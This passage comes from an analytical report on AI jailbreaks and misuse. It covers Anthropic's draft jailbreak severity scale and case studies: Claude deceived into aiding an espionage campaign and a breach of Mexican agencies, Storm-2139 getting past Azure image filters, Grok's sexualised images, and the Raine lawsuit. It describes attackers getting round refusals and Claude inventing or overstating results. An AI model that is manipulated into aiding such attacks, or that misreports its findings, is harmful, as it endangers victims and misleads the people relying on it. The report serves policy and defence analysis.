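If the axis scores behave like logarithms, adding them amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" but does not present this derivation. The derivation also helps explain why a zero for gain needs a separate rule. When the quantities are multiplied, zero gain means zero danger, but when the scores are added, high scores on the other three axes would still produce a high total.

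The draft accounts for poor answers better than a simple success rate does. If a jailbreak produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work, its capability gain is lower because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. Anthropic also considers hacking skill under capability gain and skill with language models under ease of weaponization, so a jailbreak that is very hard to operate could still give an expert hacker something new.

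*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples for both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many attack tasks rates CJS-4, while a textbook example of SQL injection, an old and well-documented way of attacking databases, rates CJS-0.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell was a severe flaw in Log4j, a record-keeping component built into a huge number of programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's rating can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

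If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large, so the assessor would have gone on to score the other three axes. If the technique had worked on that flaw alone, it would have scored zero for breadth, but only a zero for capability gain ends the assessment. The assessor could also have raised the final level, since an undiscovered critical flaw in widely used software is one of Anthropic's examples of a reason to do so.

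If someone used a jailbreak to make a present-day model find the same flaw, the capability gain would be zero, because Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it. The rating would be CJS-0 even if the jailbreak were public and worked on the first attempt.

This is reasonable, because an attacker gains nothing from information that everyone already has. It also means a rating can go out of date. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's bypass would score zero or close to it for capability gain, and a zero would make it merely informational. The same bypass might have rated much higher a few years earlier, before other models could find such flaws.

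Measuring capability gain therefore requires accurate, current knowledge of what other models can do. Nextgov wrote in July 2026 that Chinese open models were beginning to show hacking abilities similar to those of major American laboratories' models. But UK AISI, in a joint assessment with CAISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. An assessor who relied on Nextgov's description would probably score a jailbreak of a leading American model lower than one who relied on UK AISI's finding.

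### Who sets the baseline and who grades

In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and published the conclusion. Its draft refers to "widely available" tools and models but doesn't name an outside body to decide which ones qualify. AISI and CAISI are plausible candidates for that role, since they already test models from competing companies and don't sell any.

Even with a shared baseline, capability gain would measure only what one more jailbreak adds, not the danger that all of them create together. If jailbreaks of five companies' models all give users the same dangerous ability, each company can point to the other four and rate its own jailbreak at zero. Fixing any one model would achieve little, but the ability would be available to everyone because none of the five companies had fixed its model.

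A rival scale treats this situation in nearly the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10 using the formula

10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD).

BV is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. The other two terms reflect how many subjects the jailbreak works on and how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak that works on every model from every company gets 4 points for its spread alone. If the test covers 45 models from five companies, a jailbreak that works on only one model gets about 0.5. 0DIN's formula measures whether one technique works on many models, while CJS gives less weight to an ability that people can get elsewhere by any means. 0DIN's approach seems better for deciding which weaknesses the industry should fix together, and CJS seems better for judging whether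 one jailbreak justifies withdrawing one model.

Resilient Cyber warns that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem, and suggests that a body such as OWASP take it over. Its writer is a founding member of OWASP's scoring project for AI flaws, so the recommendation is not neutral. The concern is still reasonable, because a developer can get the lowest rating by deciding at the start that the capability gain is zero, even though it cannot lower a CJS level after scoring.

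Companies do not always grade themselves leniently. Microsoft, for example, rated EchoLeak as more severe than the National Vulnerability Database did. That disagreement was useful because an independent body had published its own score, so outsiders could compare the two calculations. Nobody without access to Amazon's report could make such a comparison for the Fable 5 bypass. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to create a central process for receiving jailbreak reports, assessing their severity and deciding how to respond. This would improve on the handling of Fable 5 only if the government explained its assessments, which it did not do in June.

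Resilient Cyber also criticises the draft for leaving out where a model is used, and therefore which tools and systems it can reach. CVSS has a similar weakness, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a method that considers circumstances. The omission is understandable for a general-purpose model like Fable 5, because its developer cannot know every system that customers will connect it to. Customers would have to assess that themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most will not, because most did not do so for CVSS.

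The scale does not seem to have progressed much since July. In late November 2026 Anthropic's page still described it as "an early draft", and Anthropic does not appear to have published a later version. The government can still act without a finished scale. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter of 30 June allows the Commerce Department to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, whose specific terms are not public.

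## Claude in a state-linked spying campaign

On 13 November 2025, seven months before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported that hackers had got past Claude's safeguards and broken into real organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation, which the company had detected in mid-September. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, to carry out much of the attack.

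The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions" and did not name the victims. The hackers had Claude extract data from one technology company and pick out what was proprietary. In other break-ins they took passwords, system settings and sensitive operational data. Anthropic gives no total for what they stole, so the harm to the victims is hard to judge.

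Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks. The operators misrepresented their purpose to the model, which Anthropic calls a jailbreak. After noticing the activity, the company spent ten days investigating its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The model searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic says people chose the targets and approved the important steps, at perhaps four to six points in each attack. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on it.

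The estimate is based on the number, speed and pattern of the requests, so it does not show how much of the skill came from Claude. It also seems to leave out the preparation. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system. The framework relied overwhelmingly on free security tools that any hacker could download.

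Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. If that is right, Claude mostly saved the hackers labour. They could attack more organisations at once, but Anthropic does not describe a break-in that a skilled team could not have managed without Claude.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic first announced that the attack made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

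### The case against Anthropic's account

Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well.

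Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card, another security researcher, dismissed the announcement as marketing. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator alarmed by the news that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Meta competes with Anthropic, so LeCun was not neutral either.

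Anthropic benefits from the impression that its model can do the work of a team of spies, which is a good reason to be cautious about the figure of 80 to 90 percent. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the campaign happened, because Anthropic also admitted in the report that Claude's safeguards failed and that the model invented results, both of which make its product look worse.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators of compromise privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This may have helped those organisations protect themselves, but it did not let anyone else check the account. Six months later, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) still described Anthropic's own monitoring as the only source of the detection.

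Most of the evidence for blaming China is also private. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. He added that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, since they fit other countries in the region and are easy to fake. The overlaps would be much stronger evidence if outsiders could examine them.

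Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, when they could have built something private. She suggested they wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. That is possible, but they may also have found Claude better at the job than anything they could run themselves, and expected to finish before Anthropic noticed.

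Anthropic can read its own usage logs, so its report is good evidence that someone used Claude to attack these organisations. The attribution to China and the extent of the damage are less certain, because both depend on material that Anthropic has not published.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Outsiders could examine much more of the evidence from a criminal operation that began a few months later. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found records that the attacker had left exposed online, including long conversations with Claude. Check Point Research dates the operation to between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The records contained 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led to 5,317 commands.

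Claude at first recognised the requests as an attack and refused. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that when the attacker wanted to conceal the activity, Claude replied that in honest security testing "you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker, who had misrepresented the purpose of the work, then changed approach and got past the safeguards. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that this took 40 minutes. Claude still refused some later requests, but it generated and ran about 75 percent of the remote hacking activity. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse data from 305 internal servers.

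Gambit's list of stolen material includes:

- 195 million identities and tax records;
- 15.5 million vehicle registry records, with names, addresses and taxpayer numbers;
- 3.6 million records of property owners, and 2.28 million other property records;
- records of births, marriages and deaths.

Check Point Research also lists patient files among the stolen data. The 195 million tax records cannot all belong to different living people, because Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants. Some may be duplicates or belong to companies or people who have died. Gambit also put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes, which would be less than 800 bytes per tax record even if it contained nothing else. Unless the files were compressed, each record could hold a name, an address and a few figures, but not a full tax history. A leak of that size would still expose a large part of the population.

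The number of agencies breached is less certain. Gambit first counted ten government bodies and a financial institution, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, but in its April technical report Gambit counted nine agencies. Those it named in February included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. The electoral institute said it had found no breach or unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco also denied a breach. Most of the others did not comment. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at public institutions, but Claims Journal could not establish whether these were the same breaches.

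Gambit had a commercial reason to attract attention, since it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and confirmed that the user had eventually jailbroken Claude. OpenAI also banned accounts, although it said its tools had refused the attacker's improper requests. That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's finding that GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 reports on the stolen data. Perhaps the model refused openly criminal requests but agreed to sort files, which looks like ordinary office work.

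There is therefore strong evidence that a jailbreak helped someone break into Mexican government systems, and fairly strong evidence that a great deal of data left them. There is much less evidence about what happened next. Gambit believes the attacker wanted government identities, possibly to create fraudulent ones, but did not know what, if anything, the attacker had done with them.

The people in these records could not have protected themselves by avoiding AI, since nobody can opt out of the tax register. An agency can close the flaws and replace its employees' passwords, but millions of people will keep the same birth dates, and few will move because their address was exposed. In these respects the breach was worse than EchoLeak, which could have caused the same kind of loss but had no victims that Microsoft knew of.

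Banning the accounts may not have stopped the misuse. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that Gambit's findings and a report on activity in June 2026 both describe attackers using several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1, to solve problems during their campaigns.

### How common such attacks are

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built a public list of attacks to find out how much hackers use AI. *AI Hacking Incidents (2026)* contains 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026. AI assisted a person in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran on its own in 25.

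The yearly total of attacks rose from 5 in 2023 to 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. AI carried out attack work itself in none of the 2024 attacks, 13 of the 2025 attacks and 79 of the 2026 attacks.

These figures count any use of AI, whether or not it involved a jailbreak. The list includes a fake kidnapping in 2023 that used a cloned voice and a failed attempt in 2024 to impersonate the head of the software company LastPass. Neither crime required anyone to trick a language model. Even an attacker who uses Claude may not need to get past its safeguards. Check Point Research describes Bissa Scanner, a criminal operation with more than 900 confirmed break-ins, whose operator used Claude to read and repair the attack software and decide which victims were most valuable. The researchers who found the operation documented no jailbreak, and an honest programmer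 might make many of the same requests.

Miessler's list has 289 attacks, of which 146 are graded as confirmed, 110 as strongly supported and 33 as suspected. "Confirmed" means that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator has stated, with evidence, that the attacker used AI. Anthropic's account of the spying campaign could meet that standard even if no one else has checked it. Only 57 of the attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers.

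The list also covers only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about. Some of the increase may come from AI companies and security firms looking harder and publishing more, since such reports now attract a lot of attention. The list could also be missing most attacks, because a victim often cannot tell whether a person or a program typed a command. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, says that the list has certainly missed some attacks and got others wrong. It shows that such attacks are no longer rare, but it does not give a rate of jailbreaks or a total for the damage.

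### Whether attackers need a jailbreak

A hacker whom Claude refuses can switch to an open model, which is free to download and can run on a private computer, where no company can monitor the conversation or ban the user. Criminals have also built models for hacking. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs (2025)* mentions one called Xanthorox AI, which appeared on darknet forums in early 2025.

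Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supported this argument on 24 November 2026. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI agent operate hacking tools. Most of these frameworks were designed for testing an organisation's defences with its permission. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The agency attributed their low cost largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to commercial models without permission.

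According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with tools already available to the typical attacker. But the frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. Greater speed can be a serious capability gain even if every step is old, and the draft CJS scale allows for this.

Stopping every jailbreak of Claude would not stop these attacks if open models are good enough to carry them out. Lawfare argues that open models are now extremely useful for many hacking tasks. In an independent evaluation it cites, Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model released in late January 2026, was competitive on structured security tasks with the best models Anthropic and OpenAI had two months earlier. But Kimi was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, which was a large part of Claude's work in both the spying campaign and the Mexican breach.

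Kimi 2.5 came out four months after Anthropic detected the spying campaign and about a month after the Mexican attack began. The attackers in both cases had fewer good alternatives to Claude than a hacker has now, so getting past its safeguards probably helped them more than it would today. They could still have hacked without Claude's help, but the spies would have needed more people, if Klein's estimate is right, and the Mexican attacker might have reached fewer agencies.

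In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the research organisation RAND, people who used earlier AI models on practice hacking challenges showed no statistically significant improvement and almost never solved the harder ones. RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code with newer models. It solved each in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, from simple instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking. Real break-ins are harder because practice challenges have no defenders, but the result implies that jailbreaking a strong model can help a novice much more than jailbreaking last year's model.

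Open models would therefore make jailbreaks pointless only if they kept up with the best closed ones, and UK AISI's assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that they have not. On 1 December, a week after its report on cheap tools, the NCSC warned about the most capable models in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range that AISI had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. A jailbreak that unlocked that level of skill could give an attacker hacking abilities that no free model offers.

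Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that sophisticated groups continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get around them. They would have little reason to do this if a free model served them equally well.

Attackers who use resold or stolen access to Claude can avoid being identified, and a ban matters less to them if another account is for sale. They still face Claude's refusals, so they may still need a jailbreak. Check Point Research found that Bissa Scanner's operator was collecting victims' access keys for AI services, probably so that later misuse would appear to come from the keys' owners.

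Fear of being watched also affects which models criminals choose. EvilTokens, a fraud service that Check Point Research examined, used open models from Meta to write deceptive emails. It used an OpenAI model only to translate stolen emails, a task less likely to arouse suspicion. The open models ran on a commercial provider's computers, and the service's makers had still built a jailbreak into the service. Open models can have safeguards, but an attacker who runs one privately can keep trying to get past them without anyone noticing.

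This makes monitoring valuable even when refusals fail. Claude's refusals delayed the Mexican attacker by 40 minutes. Anthropic discovered the spying campaign through monitoring and was able to warn its targets. Check Point Research says that every operation in its digest came to light through the attackers' carelessness or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' own security. An attacker who moves to a private open model may get less capable help but escapes that monitoring, so the victims have to notice the attack themselves. The NCSC says they often can, because the current frameworks are noisy. It also says ordinary security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

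## Sexual images made through Microsoft's AI service

Illegal resellers of AI access, which the NCSC partly blamed for the cheap attacks of 2026, were already operating in 2024. One group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, sold access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models from Microsoft. Some of the group's customers used the service's image generator to make sexual images of celebrities, which the content filters were supposed to block.

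In July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone had stolen a customer's access key, a kind of password that software uses to identify itself, and was using it to make sexualised images. Microsoft cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. The customers had left them exposed on a public platform.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three roles. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to users with detailed instructions, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the images. The prompt hacking came last, when users reworked refused requests and shared what got through. The earlier steps were closer to ordinary theft. Microsoft says it has since dealt with the bypasses the network used.

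### How large the operation was

Microsoft alleges in its *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) that the defendants made "thousands of harmful images", and dates the main activity from late July to mid-September 2024. It says the group would have continued if Microsoft had not replaced the stolen credentials.

The thousands of images include violent and hateful ones as well as sexual ones, so the number of sexual images of real people must be smaller. Microsoft does not say what that number is, how many people the images show, or how far they spread.

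The number of users is also uncertain. In the complaint, Microsoft lists seven. It accuses four of making intimate images of celebrities and says the other three accessed the service illegally but did not appear to break its content rules. In a May 2025 article, Microsoft counts ten users and accuses all of them of making forbidden images. An anonymous email to its lawyers described a relay with more than 3,500 users. The email is weak evidence because suspected members of the group were sending such emails to blame one another, but there were probably more users than Microsoft could trace.

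Three of the users made nothing forbidden, which suggests that some people simply wanted free access to an expensive service. Microsoft alleges that the scheme was partly meant to avoid paying for the service, and that it used up money in paying customers' accounts.

This account comes entirely from Microsoft's side of a lawsuit. The evidence that the service produced such images is good, because Microsoft can examine the service's records and attaches a hidden label to images made there, which helped investigators trace many of them. Some images may be untraceable, since the group's software could remove the label. Outsiders have less evidence for judging what each defendant did.

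### What the lawsuit achieved

Microsoft first sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation. When the court papers became public in January, the group's members speculated about who the defendants were, and some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason but kept the right to sue again.

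Microsoft's complaint includes claims about computer intrusion, racketeering, copyright, trademarks and interference with customers' contracts. The trademark claim is based on the hidden label in the images, which contains Microsoft's name. For the copyright claim about bypassing its technical protections, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, or $500,000 to $6.25 million in total. The people in the images are not parties to the case, so they would not receive any of this money. Microsoft shared information about the images and the case with the victims it knew of.

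Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes the operation as dismantled, with its sources of revenue cut off. Its entry on the case mentions no judgment, damages or arrests, though entries for other cases report arrests and prison sentences. Microsoft said in 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. If it won damages, it might struggle to collect them from defendants in four places outside the United States.

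Microsoft also claims a "powerful deterrent impact", pointing to the way members turned on each other. Their behavior shows that they were frightened of being identified, but not that they or their customers stopped making such images elsewhere. In its complaint, Microsoft calls the defendants a continuing threat.

### Why an image differs from a forbidden paragraph

A sexual image of an identifiable person can injure that person as soon as anyone else sees it, whereas the harm from forbidden text usually depends on what someone does with it next. Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, says such images are devastating whether real or synthetic. They affect victims' health, social lives and work, and many victims become consumed by trying to get an image out of circulation.

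Efforts to remove the images are unlikely ever to succeed completely. Anyone who sees an image online can save it, and a website that deletes its copy cannot delete the ones on other sites or private computers. This makes the harm harder to undo than a leaked phone number, which the victim can change. Microsoft has donated PhotoDNA, a technology that helps victims remove images, but it only works on services that use it. To avoid spreading the images further, Microsoft did not name the celebrities and left both the images and the prompts out of its court filings.

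The new capability a bypass gives its users is a poor measure of this kind of harm. Storm-2139's customers could probably have made similar pictures with an open image model, so they gained little from getting past Microsoft's filters. Such a bypass would get a very low rating or none on the draft CJS scale, which Anthropic wrote for hacking. But a fake image does the same harm to the person in it even if another program could have made it, and each additional image can harm them again.

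For the same reason, the number of successful outputs is a better measure of harm for these images than for text. It is still a rough measure, since an image its maker deletes does much less damage than one that thousands of people share.

### Grok in January 2026

People had to work to get round Microsoft's filters, but most people who made sexualised images with Grok did not need to. According to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Virginia's attorney general says that Grok's image generation and editing features reached all users in December 2025. Users of the social network X could then give Grok a photo of a real person and ask for changes in a few words. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photos posted online were enough. The victims included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors.

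Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users had Grok undress children and put them in sexualised positions, and that it produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X over eleven days. From that sample, the group estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million images were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

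"At least" is therefore not quite right. An estimate of 23,000 means that about 100 images in the sample appeared to show children. With so few images, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The estimate also depends on judging people's ages by eye, but it leaves out anything people made in Grok's separate app and website.

The three million figure needs more caution because it includes photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as explicit ones. The group did not look at the prompts, so it could not say how many pictures showed real people who had not consented. Even so, three million in eleven days is more than 11,000 an hour, so Grok would have matched Storm-2139's "thousands" of images in less than an hour even if they numbered ten thousand. Grok would have harmed far more people than Storm-2139 if even a small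 fraction of its pictures were non-consensual images of real people.

### Missing safeguards or bad actors

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok on 23 November 2026. Virginia argues that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", and that the companies left out protections that most large AI developers use. It cites Grok's system prompt, which the company had published. In it, the company told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. This case is a better argument for publishing system prompts than any in the dispute over Bing Chat, because outsiders can check what the operator told the model to do.

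Vergnolle adds that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

Grok's developer, then called xAI and now SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool. It also says it suspends accounts and informs the police when people try to break its safeguards. Some evasion did occur, and Virginia itself alleges that users openly traded jailbreaks for the limits Grok did have and that the companies were slow to respond. But the company's description fits Storm-2139's customers much better than it fits someone who typed a plain request and got the image.

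X's first public response was also about users. At the start of January, it threatened consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Grok then stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images, which Virginia says "simply made that generation profitable". X also announced changes meant to stop people from editing photos of real people into revealing clothes, but Virginia calls X's statements misleading because the separate Grok app and website could still produce such images. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on the Grok platform.

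In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was also facing lawsuits that blamed the company. The user and the company can both be responsible. Pursuing users one at a time is reasonable against a small group like Storm-2139, but it is a very slow way to deal with tens of thousands of images.

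### What explains the difference in scale

The simplest explanation is that Storm-2139's service took more effort to use. Its customers had to find the group, use its software and stolen keys, and keep trying after refusals. Anyone on X could use Grok, and its pictures appeared publicly on X as soon as it made them. A filter that determined people can get past may still stop most people, because most will not go to that much trouble.

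The two cases differed in more than their filters. Grok was part of a network with a huge audience and could edit photos of private individuals. It also came more than a year later, so its pictures may have been more convincing. Storm-2139's use of stolen accounts also limited its numbers, regardless of the filters. Some of the gap would probably have remained if Grok's filters had been as strict as Microsoft's, but it is hard to believe that such filters would have let through anything like three million sexualised images in eleven days.

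A ranking of AI companies by how often testers can jailbreak their models could miss models that grant harmful requests straight away. Testers look for requests that a model refuses and then try to change its answer, so a request granted immediately doesn't count as a jailbreak, even though the result is worse for the person in the photo. Microsoft says its filters failed thousands of times, but they still seem to have been far better than almost no filters.

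### What the law can do

Microsoft relied on laws that protect computers, software and trademarks. These laws helped because the users had broken into its service. They would be of little use against someone who makes the same image through their own account on a service that allows it.

The Take It Down Act, an American federal law of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to let people report such images. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces these duties.

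The removal duties came four months too late for the Grok episode, and they would have been of limited help. A victim has to find the image before asking for its removal, and many people could save it during the 48 hours a platform has to take it down. At the rate estimated for January, Grok would have posted more than half a million sexualised images in that time. Many would fall outside the Act, which covers nudity and sexual acts but not a picture of someone in a bikini. The Act punishes publishing such images or threatening to publish them, so it does not stop a company from offering a tool that makes them.

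Virginia and Oregon are using consumer protection law against the company. Virginia argues that the companies deceived consumers about their safeguards. It asks for $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number to be proved at trial, and wants the companies to give up any money they made from the violations. Proving deception may be easier than proving that the law required a particular safeguard. But a deception claim depends on a false promise, so it might be harder to bring against a company that openly advertised having no safeguards.

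Other governments acted sooner but have been slow to finish. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. The same month, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the investigation in October. In September, Ofcom (2026) had warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

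The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The investigation was still open in early December 2026, eleven months after the scandal.

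The European Union has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Michael McNamara, one of the members of parliament who steered the law, called it an "outright ban on AI nudification apps" in European Parliament's *AI Act*. For general image generators, it works more like a duty of care. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems built to make such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them.

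The second part would separate the two cases fairly well. Microsoft filtered both requests and images, monitored for abuse and replaced the stolen keys, so it could argue that its measures were reasonable even though some people got past them. Grok's developer would find it much harder to defend what it offered in January. A company that breaks the ban can be fined €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes a national regulator as saying that the practical arrangements for enforcement "are not yet fully defined".

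Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. The criticism is fair for X, which already had to assess these risks. But the new ban also covers the makers of "nudify" apps that are far too small to count as very large platforms. It also applies before anyone has published an image, which matters more here than for most harms because nobody can be sure of removing every copy.

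## The Raine lawsuit and the dispute over bypassed safeguards

In August 2025 a California couple, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The person harmed in this case was the user, whereas the people in Grok's sexualised pictures usually hadn't asked for them. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing in part that Adam got around ChatGPT's safeguards.

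If OpenAI is right about that, he used text to make a model act against its maker's intentions, which is prompt hacking. The alleged bypass took no expertise and had no malicious purpose, unlike the deception that spies used on Claude. But the family rejects OpenAI's description, so whether this was prompt hacking is part of the dispute.

### What the family alleges

The *First Amended Complaint*, a later version of the suit by the Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, gives the family's fullest account. The Raines say Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about his mental health by late autumn. They allege that it encouraged him to rely on it instead of his family, gave him information about methods of suicide and never ended a conversation. No court has yet tested these allegations.

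The family blames the design of GPT-4o, the model he used. They say OpenAI built it to flatter users, remember personal details and prolong conversations. Citing press reports, they also say the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch the model a day before a Google event.

The Raine family also alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules twice. From July 2022, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content promoting or depicting self-harm. In May 2024, days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard, and not to change the subject or end the conversation. The family says that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to "take extra care in risky situations". They also say Adam went from a few dozen chats a day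 in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing does not show that the new rules contributed to the increase.

The family points out that OpenAI already blocks requests for copyrighted text, such as a whole book, and argues that it could have stopped these conversations too. The comparison is only partly fair, because recognizing distress requires interpreting what someone means, which is harder than matching a known passage. But the family also alleges that OpenAI's systems had detected many signs of danger. If so, the difficulty of detection would not explain why the conversations continued.

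### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the full chat history showed the teenager's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also referred to his mental health before he started using ChatGPT.

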